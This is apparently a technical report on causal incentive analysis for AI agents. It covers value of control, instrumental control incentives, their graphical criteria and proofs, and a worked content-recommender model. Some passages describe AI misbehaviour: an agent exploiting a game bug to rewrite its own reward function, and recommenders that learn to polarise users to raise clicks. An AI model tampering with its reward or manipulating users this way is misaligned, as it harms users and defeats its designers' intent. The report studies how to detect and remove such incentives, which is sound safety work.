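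Value of control therefore measures the control that an agent still lacks. If a recommender gained complete power over its users' opinions, the value of controlling those opinions would be zero, even if all its clicks depended on changing them. Carey and colleagues objected that the old notion overstates an agent's incentives. In a particular model it can also understate them, because the value of control is zero for a variable that the agent already exploits fully.

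The second model has the opposite combination. Only X = 2 gives a utility above 0, and the agent cannot reach it. If a wizard gave the agent control over X, its utility would rise by 1. But both of the agent's decisions lead to a utility of 0, and so does combining either decision with the value X would have had under the other. The two sides of the definition are therefore always equal, and there is no instrumental control incentive.

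Here X is useful to control, and the agent has some control over it, since it can choose between 0 and 1. The answer to both parts of the 2021 question is therefore yes, but the incentive is still absent because the agent's control is not the kind that would be useful. Separate tests for usefulness and influence would miss this, whereas the nested counterfactual checks whether the values that the decision can produce affect utility.

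These models are consistent with the result about graphs because a graph can admit the two incentives through different models. The graph D → X → U admits both, but finding one of them in a particular system doesn't show that the system has the other.

The second model also shows that the revision only partly resolves the chess example. Moves often cause opponents to resign, so a natural diagram of the game would have an arrow from the program's move to the opponent's resignation. With that arrow, both criteria allow an incentive on resignation. If this particular opponent would not resign after any of the available moves, the new *definition* gives the right answer for the full model. But the new *criterion* uses only the graph, so it can rule the incentive out only when the diagram has no path from the move to the resignation.

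### The case for keeping the old notion

The revised criterion excludes any variable that the agent cannot influence according to the diagram. If the diagram is wrong about this, the exclusion is wrong too. Everitt and colleagues had already pointed out in 2019 that a model is often an approximation of reality, and that an agent may find forms of influence that its designers did not foresee. They give the example of the video game Super Mario World, in which a player can make the game run arbitrary code by choosing the right sequence of actions. An agent trained to play it could in principle use this to rewrite its reward function and collect the maximum reward without finishing the game.

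A designer who didn't know about the trick would draw arrows from the agent's moves to the state of the game, and from the state of the game and the reward function to the reward. The designer would not draw an arrow from the moves to the reward function. On this diagram, the 2020 criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on the reward function. The 2019 criterion allows an intervention incentive on it, so the designer would at least learn that the agent would gain from changing it.

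This advantage is general. Suppose a diagram is correct except that it omits some arrows out of the decision, and the corrected diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X. The corrected diagram then has a path from the decision to X and on to a utility node. The part after X cannot pass back through the decision, so it uses none of the missing arrows. That part was therefore already in the faulty diagram, and the 2019 criterion allowed an incentive on X there. An analyst who fears that the agent can affect more than the diagram shows can use the old criterion without missing any variable for that reason. The criterion can still miss variables when the missing arrow is somewhere else, for example between X and the utility.

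The 2021 paper kept the older notion, which it called value of control, alongside the new one. In its example of a recommender that selects posts to get clicks, the graph admits positive value of control for every variable except the decision. These variables include the user's original opinions and a model of the user's opinions, which the choice of posts cannot affect. Only the user's influenced opinions and the clicks lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so only they admit an instrumental control incentive.

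Not everything on the longer list is a cause for concern. A recommender rewarded for actual clicks would gain from a more accurate model of its users, and its designers may want that too. But Everitt and colleagues also consider a redesigned system that is rewarded for the clicks such a model predicts. That system would gain from a corrupted model that predicted a click on every post. The 2020 criterion rules out an incentive to corrupt the model because the diagram has no arrow from the posts to the model. But since the model still has value of control, the designers should make sure that the real system has no such connection either.

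In a 2023 forum post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate value of control and instrumental control incentives with a simpler example. Mr Jones decides whether to run his sprinkler after seeing the weather forecast and whether the newspaper has arrived. He wants green grass, which depends on the sprinkler and the weather. He may value control over the grass, the weather, and the forecast, which he would like to be more accurate. Control over the newspaper has no value to him, because the newspaper can affect the grass only through an observation he can ignore. Of these variables, only the grass admits an instrumental control incentive, because it is the only one the sprinkler affects.

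Everitt and colleagues write that value of control shows which variables an agent would like to influence if it could. They also explain why the newer notion needed its own definition. Giving Mr Jones full control of something he can already influence, and seeing whether he does better, would measure value of control again rather than whether he wants to control that thing.

The 2019 criterion's longer list includes both the weather and the forecast, without distinguishing between them. Mr Jones cannot change the weather, but he could easily pay for a better forecast. The diagram leaves this option out because its only decision is about the sprinkler, so someone who knows his circumstances still has to judge which of the two he might find a way to influence.

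## The 2021 theorem: a path from the decision through the variable to utility

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues combined the 2019 and 2020 preprints into a single conference paper. They kept the nested counterfactual of 2020 but reworded the definition. In their version, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on X in a decision context c if, for all optimal policies π\*,

E_π\*[U_{X_d} | c] ≠ E_π\*[U | c].

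The word "instrumental" was new. Carey and colleagues had already written in 2020 that control incentives are a guide to an agent's instrumental goals.

The 2020 definition has the same inequality, but requires that for each optimal policy, the two sides differ for some context c and some decision d. The 2021 wording fixes the context first, so the inequality must hold in that one context for every optimal policy. It also doesn't specify whether the inequality must hold for every d or only for some d. On the most natural reading of d, the two definitions agree about every model with one decision.

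### Which decision d?

If the inequality had to hold for every d, no model could have the incentive. Every model has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. If this policy chooses d₀ in context c, making X behave as if the agent had chosen d₀ changes nothing. The two sides are then equal for d = d₀, so the inequality fails for this policy.

So the inequality needs to hold for only some d, but that could mean one d for all optimal policies or a different d for each. The choice between these readings matters in some models. Suppose Ann goes to one of two cafés, A or B, and texts Ben to say which. Ben always goes where the text tells him. The utility is 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't, and X is the café where Ben ends up. Ann does equally well with either café.

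If Ann's policy is to go to A, then d = B makes a difference, because it sends Ben to B while Ann waits at A. But d = B makes no difference if her policy is to go to B, since Ben goes there anyway, so the test has to use d = A. No single d works for both policies, although under each the meeting depends on Ann's effect on Ben. It makes more sense to let d vary with the policy, as the 2020 definition does explicitly. The completeness proof by Everitt and colleagues fits this reading, since it checks the inequality only for d = 0.

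### One context for all policies, or one for each?

Fixing the context first seems to make the 2021 definition stricter. Suppose a shopkeeper can sell the day's stock either by putting out a sign, which works by drawing in passers-by, or by phoning regular customers. Either method sells everything, on weekdays and at weekends alike. Let X be the number of passers-by who come in. Compare two optimal policies:

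- sign on weekdays, phone at weekends;
- phone on weekdays, sign at weekends.

Each policy relies on passers-by in one context, which is enough for the 2020 definition. The 2021 definition also requires that context to be the same for every policy, and here it differs. The definitions would therefore disagree if these were the only optimal policies. But the shopkeeper could also use the phone every day, which is also optimal and never relies on passers-by, so there is no incentive under either definition.

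The same trick works in every model with one decision. What the agent observes doesn't depend on what it then decides, so each context has the same probability under every policy. The expected utility of a policy π is therefore

E_π[U] = Σ_c Pr(c) · E_π[U | c],

where the sum runs over the contexts that can occur. A policy is optimal exactly when it does as well as possible in each of them, so the agent can take its behaviour in one context from one optimal policy and its behaviour in another context from a different one, and the result is still optimal.

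Suppose that a model has no incentive on X by the 2021 definition. Then for each context c there is an optimal policy π_c under which the two sides of the inequality are equal in c for every d. The policy π′ that follows π_c in each context c is also optimal. Changing X to X_d never changes the context. If X is downstream of the decision, it cannot affect what the agent saw beforehand, and if it is not downstream, it keeps its actual value. Both sides of the inequality in context c therefore depend only on what the policy does in c. So they are equal under π′ in every context, and the model has no incentive on X by the 2020 definition either.

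The converse is immediate. If one context works for all optimal policies, then each optimal policy has a context that works.

This argument can fail when there are several decisions. An earlier decision can change how often later contexts occur, and a later choice may be good only in combination with a particular earlier one. Mixing two optimal policies can then produce a bad one.

### The criterion on a six-node graph

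The theorem is:

**A graph with a single decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to a utility node.**

Everitt and colleagues describe the incentive as a hybrid of value of control and *responsiveness*, an older term for whether a decision affects a variable. In the graph, responsiveness requires the section of the path from the decision D to the variable X, and value of control requires the section from X to a utility node.

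Consider a controller that sets the heating in an office once a day, after reading the outdoor temperature. Its utility is the comfort of the people inside. The graph has six nodes and these arrows:

- heating setting → boiler output → room temperature → comfort;
- outdoor temperature → heating setting;
- outdoor temperature → room temperature;
- boiler output → gas bill.

| Variable | Directed path from the setting to it? | Directed path from it to comfort? | Does the graph admit the incentive? |
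|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | No | Yes | No |
| Heating setting | Yes, of length zero | Yes | Yes |
| Boiler output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Room temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comfort | Yes | Yes, of length zero | Yes |
| Gas bill | Yes | No | No |

The outdoor temperature affects comfort, and the controller may well choose a different setting on a cold day, but no setting changes the outdoor temperature.

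The controller affects the gas bill every day, perhaps a great deal, but the bill has no effect on comfort. The bill is a side effect, and a controller that maximises comfort could increase it without limit. The boiler output that warms the room also burns gas, so an incentive on boiler output can push the bill in a predictable direction even though there is no incentive on the bill itself. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

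The designers might respond by adding a second utility node, cost, with an arrow from the gas bill. That creates the path heating setting → boiler output → gas bill → cost, so the new graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the bill. The designers want this incentive, but the graph doesn't show whether the agent has a reason to lower the bill or to raise it, because that depends on the function for cost.

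### Soundness: without the path, X makes no difference

To prove soundness, suppose that the graph has no directed path from D through X to a utility node. Then either no directed path leads from D to X, or none leads from X to a utility node. If both existed, joining them would give the missing path, because two such paths can share no node other than X in a graph without directed cycles.

Let π be any policy and d any decision in any compatible model, and let ε be a fixed setting of all the noise variables. Every variable then has a definite value, such as X(ε) for X.

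Suppose that no directed path leads from D to X.

1. D is not an ancestor of X, so one can calculate X from the noise without using D.
2. Changing the decision to d therefore leaves X as it was: X_d(ε) = X(ε).
3. Setting X to the value it already has changes nothing else in the model, so U_{X_d}(ε) = U(ε).

Suppose instead that no directed path leads from X to a utility node.

1. X is not an ancestor of any utility node, so one can calculate every utility without using X.
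2. Setting X to any value x therefore leaves total utility as it was: U_x(ε) = U(ε).
3. Whatever value X_d(ε) has, it is one of these values x, so again U_{X_d}(ε) = U(ε).

Either way, the two utilities are equal for every setting of the noise. They must then have the same average over the settings that produce any given context c:

E_π[U_{X_d} | c] = E_π[U | c].

Since this holds for every c and every d, the model has no instrumental control incentive on X.

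One optimal policy for which the two sides are always equal would be enough to rule out the incentive, but the proof holds for any policy π, optimal or not. Even a half-trained heating controller, or one that picks its settings at random, does not gain or lose any comfort through its effect on the gas bill. The 2019 criterion gives a weaker guarantee, because value of control compares only the best results the agent could get with and without control over X.

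The equality also holds for each setting of the noise, not just on average. So the whole probability distribution of utility stays the same, and the result covers an agent that cares about its worst outcomes as well as its average. The proof doesn't use the assumption that the noise variables are independent.

### Completeness: copying the decision along the path

For completeness, suppose that the graph does have a path from D through X to a utility node. The task is to find at least one compatible model with an instrumental control incentive on X. Everitt and colleagues use the same construction as the 2020 paper. Write the path as

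D = Z₀ → Z₁ → … → Zₙ = U,

where X is one of the Zᵢ. Every variable can be 0 or 1. Each variable on the path after D copies the one before it, so Z₁ = Z₀, Z₂ = Z₁, and so on. Every variable off the path is always 0. The noise can have any distribution, because no function uses it.

The copying makes U equal to D, and any other utility nodes are always 0. The only optimal policy is therefore D = 1, which gives a utility of 1. The observations are all upstream of the decision, so none of them is on the path, and the agent always sees zeros.

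Now let X take the value that it would have had under d = 0. That value is 0, since the copying would have carried the 0 from D to X. The later variables on the path copy it, and the utility is 0. In the only context that occurs,

E_π\*[U_{X_0} | c] = 0 and E_π\*[U | c] = 1.

The two sides differ under the only optimal policy, so the model has the incentive by both the 2020 and the 2021 definitions.

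In the heating example, with X as the room temperature, the construction gives these values:

| | Outdoor temperature | Heating setting | Boiler output | Room temperature | Comfort | Gas bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Room temperature as if the setting were 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is unrealistic, since the boiler runs at full output without adding to the gas bill and the weather never changes. It is still compatible with the graph, because a function may ignore any of its inputs.

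### Why the proof chooses its own functions

The construction depends on being able to choose the model's functions. Suppose the boiler also makes noise, which affects comfort, so the graph gains the path boiler output → noise level → comfort. Let the boiler output copy the heating setting, and let both the room temperature and the noise level copy the boiler output. If comfort is the room temperature minus the noise level, it is always 0. The graph still has a path from the heating setting through the boiler output to comfort, but this model has no incentive on boiler output because its good and bad effects cancel out.

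The proof avoids this problem by using a model in which only one path has an effect. For example, it can keep the path through room temperature and assume that noise has no effect on comfort. No other path can then cancel the effect along this path. One path is enough because a graph admits the incentive if at least one compatible model has it.

A single system can have all the incentives that its graph admits. The proof doesn't show this, because it may use a different model for each variable, but a small change to the construction does. Let each variable downstream of the decision D be the sum of its parents, and let every other variable except D be 0. If D = 0, every variable is 0. If D = 1, each downstream variable equals the number of directed paths to it from D, because the effects along different paths add up and never cancel.

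Total utility under D = 1 is the number of directed paths from D to utility nodes, so D = 1 is the only optimal policy if there is at least one such path. If X takes the value it would have had under D = 0, the agent loses one unit of utility for each of these paths that passes through X. In the heating example with the noisy boiler, comfort is 2 with the heating on. It falls to 1 if the room temperature takes the value it would have with the heating off, and to 0 if the boiler output does. Every variable that one of these paths passes through has an instrumental control incentive in this one model, so a designer whose graph admits several incentives cannot rule out that more than one is present.

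### When X is the decision or a utility node

The theorem also applies when X is at either end of the path. If X is the decision itself, then X_d is just d, and the nested counterfactual becomes U_d, the utility if the agent's decision were d. There is then no distinction between acting through X and acting in other ways. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on its own decision exactly when, in some context, one decision has a lower expected utility than another. An optimal policy avoids the worse decision in that context, so replacing its choice with the worse one lowers expected utility. The graph admits this incentive whenever there is a directed path from D to a utility node.

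If X is the only utility node, the nested counterfactual is again U_d, because it sets the utility to the value it would have had under d. So in a model with one utility node, the agent has an incentive on its utility exactly when it has one on its decision. The word "instrumental" fits this case badly, since utility is the agent's final goal.

With several utility nodes, the two incentives can come apart. Suppose a courier decides whether to take a job, with D = 1 if she does. The job brings in an income of 1 and costs 1 in fuel, so the utility nodes are

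U₁ = D and U₂ = −D.

Total utility is 0 whatever she decides, so both choices are optimal and she has no incentive on the decision itself, but she does have one on her income. If she takes the job but her income is what it would have been without it, the total is 0 − 1 = −1. If she turns the job down but her income is what it would have been with it, the total is 1 − 0 = 1. If she randomises, at least one of the two values of d still changes her expected total. Her decision affects her utility through income, but an equal and opposite effect through fuel cancels this out.

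### Why value of information needs a harder proof

The copying construction works for control because every arrow on the path points towards the utility, so each variable can pass on the value it receives. The construction does not work for *value of information*, which the 2019 paper called an observation incentive. A variable X has value of information if adding an arrow from X to the decision would raise the highest expected utility the agent can achieve. This definition applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision, because otherwise the new arrow would create a loop.

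Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph admits value of information for X exactly when X is a requisite observation after an arrow from X to the decision is added. Soundness follows from d-separation, but completeness needs a further argument. An open path guarantees only that some model makes X and the utility dependent, and the best decision may stay the same even when X changes the expected utility.

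For example, suppose the heating controller has no outdoor sensor, so the graph has no arrow from the outdoor temperature to the heating setting. Let the outdoor temperature be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the setting also be 0 or 1. The boiler output copies the setting, the room temperature is the sum of boiler output and outdoor temperature, and comfort equals the room temperature. Comfort is one unit higher on a warm day, whatever the controller does. But the best setting is 1 every day, so adding a sensor would not increase comfort.

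The sensor is useful only if the best decision varies with the weather. Multiplying signs, as in the 2019 completeness proof, makes it vary. Let the outdoor temperature and the setting each be −1 or 1, and let the room temperature be the *product* of the outdoor temperature and the boiler output. The controller can then always get a comfort of 1 with the sensor, but can expect at most 0 without it. In the copying model, value of information would be zero for every variable, because that model contains no uncertainty.

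This graph is an easy case because the outdoor temperature has its own directed path to comfort. In general, some arrows on the open path from X to the utility can point back toward X, and the path may be open only because the agent observes certain other variables. The proof then needs the same chains of hidden signs as the proof for the 2019 criterion.

Such paths may also cross, so one variable has to carry several signals at once. The same problem arises for the response incentive, and Carey and colleagues dealt with it in 2020 by giving almost every variable a separate coordinate for each path. If the open path has m colliders, each of these variables becomes a list of m + 4 numbers, each −1, 0 or 1. In the copying construction for control, each node only has to hold a 0 or a 1.

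The criterion for value of information is also much older than its proof. Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon published it in 1998, and Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen tried to prove it complete a year later. Everitt and colleagues claim to have given the first correct proof of completeness, which covers only problems with one decision. For problems with several decisions, Carey's work in 2024 was still only a step towards a complete criterion.

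## From a possible incentive to an actual one: a content recommender in numbers

A causal graph can show that an incentive is possible, but the system's functions and probabilities determine whether the system has that incentive and whether it changes what the system does. The recommender from the 2021 paper is a convenient example because a small model of it has only one number to vary.

Let D be the posts a user sees in a week, either neutral (D = 0) or polarising (D = 1). O is the user's opinion, either not polarised (O = 0) or polarised (O = 1), and U is the number of clicks. The posts affect the opinion, and both affect the clicks, so the graph has the path D → O → U as well as a direct arrow D → U. The graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on O.

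The rest of the model uses invented numbers. A user's opinion is polarised with probability 0.1 after neutral posts and 0.6 after polarising ones. The clicks are

U = 5 + kO for neutral posts and U = 4 + kO for polarising posts.

Polarising posts thus directly reduce clicks by one, and k is the number of extra clicks from a polarised user. A positive k represents the worry, which Carey and colleagues take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a recommender may change its users in ways that make their clicks easier to predict.

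The model also needs noise that determines which users change. For example, of every ten users, one might become polarised whatever posts they see, five only after seeing polarising posts, and four never. Other divisions would fit the same two probabilities, 0.1 and 0.6. The average of U_{O_d} depends only on those probabilities, not on the division chosen, because the noise in opinion is independent of the noise in clicks.

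### Three values of k

Neutral posts get 5 + 0.1k clicks on average, and polarising posts get 4 + 0.6k.

At k = 0, opinion has no effect on clicks. Neutral posts are the better choice, with 5 clicks against 4 for polarising posts. They would still get 5 clicks if opinion responded as it does to polarising posts, so the model has no incentive on opinion, although its graph admits one.

At k = 1, neutral posts get 5.1 clicks and polarising posts get 4.6, so neutral posts are still the only optimal choice. But if the recommender showed neutral posts while opinion responded as it does to polarising ones, it would get 5 + 0.6 = 5.6 clicks. This differs from 5.1, so the control incentive is present.

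At k = 4, polarising posts get 6.4 clicks and neutral posts get 5.4. If opinion responded to polarising posts as it does to neutral ones, polarising posts would get only 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 clicks. The effect through opinion now adds 2.0 clicks, more than the one click that polarising posts lose directly.

The best choice switches where 5 + 0.1k = 4 + 0.6k, which is at k = 2.

| k | Neutral posts | Polarising posts | Best choice | Best choice, but with opinion as after the other posts | Incentive on opinion |
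|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Neutral | 5.0 | No |
| 1 | 5.1 | 4.6 | Neutral | 5.6 | Yes |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | Either | 6.2 if neutral, 4.2 if polarising | Yes |
| 4 | 5.4 | 6.4 | Polarising | 4.4 | Yes |

The graph *permits* the incentive for every value of k because it contains no numbers. The incentive is *present* in the model whenever k is not 0, but it is *decisive* for behaviour only when k is greater than 2.

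### When an incentive decides behaviour

One way to test whether an incentive is decisive is to ask whether the agent would choose differently if its decision did not affect the variable. In their 2023 forum post, Everitt and colleagues attribute this test to Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner and note that it leads to the same graphical condition as their own definition. The test and the definition can still give different answers for a particular model. If the posts could not affect opinion, neutral posts would get one more click than polarising ones at every k. The recommender would therefore still show neutral posts at k = 1, but at k = 4 it would switch from polarising posts to neutral ones.

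Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use a similar test in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They call user tampering "learnable" if influencing the user's preferences would raise the system's expected reward. A system "exploits" it if, in some state, its policy recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations could not change preferences.

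This second definition doesn't specify what the user's preferences would be in that other world. In the model above this makes no difference, because the effects of posts and opinion are added together. But suppose neutral posts always got 5 clicks, while polarising posts got 4 from an unpolarised user and 9 from a polarised one. Neutral posts would be best if the user stayed unpolarised whatever posts they saw, and polarising posts would be best if the user stayed polarised. Whether a recommender that shows polarising posts passes the test would then depend on which of these worlds we compare it with.

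The answer can also vary between users. Suppose that k = 0 for half the users and k = 4 for the rest, and that the recommender can tell them apart before it chooses. It has no incentive to control opinion in the decision context where k = 0, but it does where k = 4, and that incentive determines which posts it shows.

Kasirzadeh and Evans found a contrast of this kind in a simulation. Their recommender chose 30 articles in a row for each user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. They designed the simulated users so that seeing articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own. The recommender learned its policy by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoided the version that uses neural networks because it might have settled on a harmless policy even when a more rewarding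 one existed.

With the two left-wing users, the learned policy first tried centrist and left-wing articles. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks at the time but made the user more likely to click on left-wing articles later. Kasirzadeh and Evans report such exploitation for four of their five simulated users, all but the centrist, who presumably had no opposing side to react against. Because the polarising effect was written into the simulation, the result is evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and use such an effect, but not that real users respond this way.

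### How large is the incentive?

At k = 4, the effect through opinion is 2.0 clicks. But if posts could no longer affect opinion, and opinion stayed as it is after neutral posts, the recommender would lose only 1.0 click. The two figures differ because the nested counterfactual keeps the polarising posts, which gives 4.4 clicks, whereas a recommender that could choose again would return to neutral posts and get 5.4.

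The value of control is different again, at 2.6 clicks. With full control over opinion, the recommender would make every user polarised and then show neutral posts, which get more clicks from any given user. It would get 9 clicks instead of 6.4.

| | k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in clicks if opinion responded as to the other posts | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Loss if the posts could no longer affect opinion | 0 | 1.0 |
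| Gain from full control over opinion (value of control) | 0.9 | 2.6 |

Carey and colleagues suggest reading the nested counterfactual, to a first approximation, as a sign that the agent could gain from controlling the variable or would lose from no longer controlling it. The row for the nested counterfactual has an example of each. At k = 1, the recommender cannot get the extra 0.5 clicks, because it cannot show neutral posts and still polarise users as much as polarising posts would. At k = 4, it already gets the 2.0 clicks and would lose them if it no longer controlled the variable.

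The middle row shows how much the platform would lose by protecting its users' opinions. The graph does not determine any of these figures, and the forum post lists how to measure an agent's degree of influence as a question for future work.

### A difference, not a gain

The graph also does not show the direction of the incentive, as with the gas bill in the heating example. Suppose k = −1, so polarised users click less. Neutral posts get 4.9 clicks, but would get 4.4 if opinion responded to them as it does to polarising posts. There is still an incentive on opinion, but the recommender now gains from leaving users unpolarised.

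An agent can even have an incentive on a variable when its own effect on that variable costs it utility, like the lecturer whose recording added 30 marks. In a simpler case, D and X are each 0 or 1, with

X = D and U = 2D − X.

For instance, D = 1 might mean sensational headlines and X might be the reader's annoyance. The agent chooses D = 1 because it gives 2 − 1 = 1, while D = 0 gives 0. If the agent still chose D = 1 but X took the value it would have had under D = 0, the agent would get 2. It therefore has an instrumental control incentive on X, even though the annoyance lowers its utility.

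Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term *instrumental goal* for what many readers would expect "incentive" to mean. An agent has an instrumental goal to influence a variable in a certain way only if it can do so and this raises its expected reward. The agent above has no instrumental goal to cause annoyance. Kasirzadeh and Evans apply "instrumental control incentive" more broadly, to any variable on a path from a decision to a utility. This is the condition under which the 2021 paper says a graph *admits* the incentive. So when they say that a recommender has an incentive on its users' opinions, they are making a claim about its diagram.

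Even if the definition required a gain, it would not be a test of behaviour. With k = −1, the recommender shows neutral posts, and their effect on opinion is better for it than the effect of polarising posts would be. But it would show neutral posts even if posts had no effect on opinion, because neutral posts also get more clicks directly.

### What ties do

The earlier example of the three posts showed that a tie between optimal policies can remove the incentive. In symbols, let D be 0, 1 or 2, where D = 1 is the post that changes the user's opinion. X is 1 if D = 1 and 0 otherwise. U is 1 if X = 1 or D = 2, and 0 otherwise.

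| Decision | X | U | U if X were as under D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both D = 1 and D = 2 are optimal, but D = 2 does equally well whatever X is, so the model has no instrumental control incentive on X.

If D = 2 gives a utility of 0.99 instead of 1, D = 1 becomes the only optimal decision and the incentive appears. The nested counterfactual lowers utility from 1 to 0, although the agent could stop using X and lose only 0.01. If D = 2 gives 1.01, it is the only optimal decision, and again there is no incentive.

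A tie between policies removes an incentive only if at least one of them does equally well whatever effect the decision has on X. In the original recommender at k = 2, neutral and polarising posts both get 5.2 clicks, but the clicks depend on opinion under either choice, so the incentive remains.

Since training might still produce the tied policy that uses X, a cautious designer could ask instead whether *some* optimal policy depends on X. The graphical criterion would stay the same, because the soundness proof covers every policy and the model in the completeness proof has only one optimal policy, which makes "all" and "some" equivalent there.

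### Rewarding predicted clicks

Carey and colleagues observe that the recommender has an incentive to control the user's opinion only if the posts influence that opinion and the changed opinion influences the recommender's objective. Designers can do little about the first condition, but they choose the objective. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, instead of the clicks the user actually makes.

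In the original diagram, the path to remove is posts → influenced opinion → clicks. In the redesigned diagram, predicted clicks depend only on the posts and on the user model, which describes the user's original opinion. The posts still affect the user's opinion, but no arrow leads from the influenced opinion to the utility, so the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on that opinion. The path posts → predicted clicks remains, and so does the incentive on predicted clicks. The designers want this incentive because it gives the recommender a reason to choose posts that suit the user.

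Suppose neutral posts do not change opinion, so that a user is originally polarised with probability 0.1. At k = 4, the correct predictions for the original user are 5 + 0.4 = 5.4 clicks for neutral posts and 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 for polarising ones. The redesigned recommender therefore shows neutral posts, as it would for any value of k. The platform then gets 5.4 actual clicks instead of 6.4.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats this redesign as a special case of a more general method. The method trains an agent on the reward it would get if a sensitive variable, such as opinion, behaved as it would under some default action. With neutral posts as the default, the score for polarising posts is U_{O_0}, which is again 4.4. The training objective is therefore the nested counterfactual that the 2021 paper used to define the incentive.

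The designer has to choose the default, which can come from a trusted policy, a rule for how opinions normally develop, or the user's opinion at the start. Any of these removes the incentive, as long as the default doesn't depend on what the agent does. Farquhar and colleagues classify the redesign as the third kind. They warn that such effects are generally impossible to identify from experiments when the effects extend over more than one time step, so a designer needs either a simulation or further assumptions.

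Farquhar and colleagues tried all three defaults in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and the training process regularly replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. Scoring recommenders under any of the defaults slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, although some drift continued as a side effect.

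### When the prediction contains the effect

The redesign works only if the predicted clicks are those of the *original* user. Everitt and colleagues state that the prediction must exclude any effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions.

Suppose the designers ignore the condition and fit the user model to last year's records. Users who saw a week of polarising posts became polarised 60% of the time and, at k = 4, clicked 6.4 times on average. The model learns to predict 6.4 clicks for polarising posts and 5.4 for neutral ones, so the redesigned recommender shows polarising posts, as the original did.

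The recommender's diagram is the same as when the predictions were correct, and by the definition it still has no incentive on opinion. A change in this user's opinion would not alter the prediction, so the recommender gains nothing from changing the opinion. The users still end up just as polarised, even though the theorem holds.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) raises this objection and adds to the ordinary diagram a node for each variable's *mechanism*, the function or policy that determines the variable's value. If the user model is fitted to past clicks, how opinions respond to posts affects the model's predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. Suppose users in the example became harder to influence, so that only 20% were polarised after a week of polarising posts. A newly fitted model would predict 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 clicks for polarising posts, and the recommender would switch to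 neutral ones. *Discovering Agents* suggests that a system whose policy adapts like this can be said to influence its users in a goal-directed way.

The paper concludes that the example casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis, since the same diagram fits both versions of the system. That is a fair criticism of anyone who calls the redesign safe based on its diagram alone. The 2021 paper did not do this, since it also stated the condition in words, but a designer has to check that condition by looking at how the user model was trained.

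Everitt and colleagues suggest training the user model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. Carey and colleagues proposed two ways to do this in 2020. One is to show each user only one post while collecting the data, and the other is to use a prediction model that treats posts as independent of one another. The first is safer, because a model that treats posts as independent can still overestimate clicks on polarising ones if its data come from people who had already seen many of them.

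Even a user model that meets the condition at first will go out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics for reasons of their own. A recommender that relies on the old model would go on showing this user very little about politics. If the designers update the model from the user's recent clicks, however, the posts can affect it through the user's opinion:

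posts → influenced opinion → recent clicks → updated user model → later predicted clicks.

If the recommender's objective includes those later predictions, the graph again admits an incentive to control opinion. To avoid this, the designers would have to separate changes in opinion caused by the posts from those that would have happened anyway, a problem Kasirzadeh and Evans regard as unsolved.

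## How often does a model lack an incentive that its graph allows?

In the recommender, the incentive on opinion was absent only when k was exactly 0. If every system were like this, a designer could assume that an incentive that the graph allows is nearly certain to be present, because a real-world value is hardly ever exactly 0.

Everitt and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019. After admitting that their criteria can overstate incentives, they pointed out that d-separation has the same weakness, and that Christopher Meek had given an answer to it in 1995: almost every distribution shows all the dependences that its graph permits. This result, they wrote, "could likely be adapted" to incentives. (Their sentence about Meek says that he proved it for incentives, but his paper is about independence.)

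The adaptation works for instrumental control incentives but not for incentives that depend on information. Even where it works, a designer can conclude less from it than "almost every" suggests.

### Meek's result

A distribution is *faithful* to a graph if its only independences are the ones that d-separation implies. Many methods for learning a causal graph from data assume faithfulness, and critics asked how anyone could be confident that it holds. Meek's *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (1995) gives a partial answer.

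The simplest case is a graph A → B in which both variables can be 0 or 1, and A takes each value some of the time. Let p be the probability that B = 1 when A = 0, and q the probability that B = 1 when A = 1. The arrow allows B to depend on A, and the two are independent only if p = q. The possible pairs (p, q) form a square, and the pairs with p = q form its diagonal. The diagonal has no area, so the probability that a pair picked at random makes A and B independent is zero.

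Meek proved the same for every graph whose variables have finitely many values. His parameters are the entries in the variables' probability tables. An independence that d-separation doesn't imply can hold only if certain polynomials in these parameters equal zero. Meek constructed a distribution in which the variables are dependent, so at least one of these polynomials is nonzero somewhere. Such a polynomial equals zero only on a set of *measure zero*, which means a set with no area or volume, like the diagonal. A graph has only finitely many possible independences, and finitely many sets of measure zero still have measure zero when combined. So if the parameters come from any smooth probability distribution, the chance of an unfaithful model is zero.

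### The same argument for instrumental control incentives

The adaptation here is this report's own, as Everitt and colleagues did not carry it out in 2019. It needs more parameters than Meek used because probability tables don't determine nested counterfactuals, as the two models of the lawn and the sprinkler showed.

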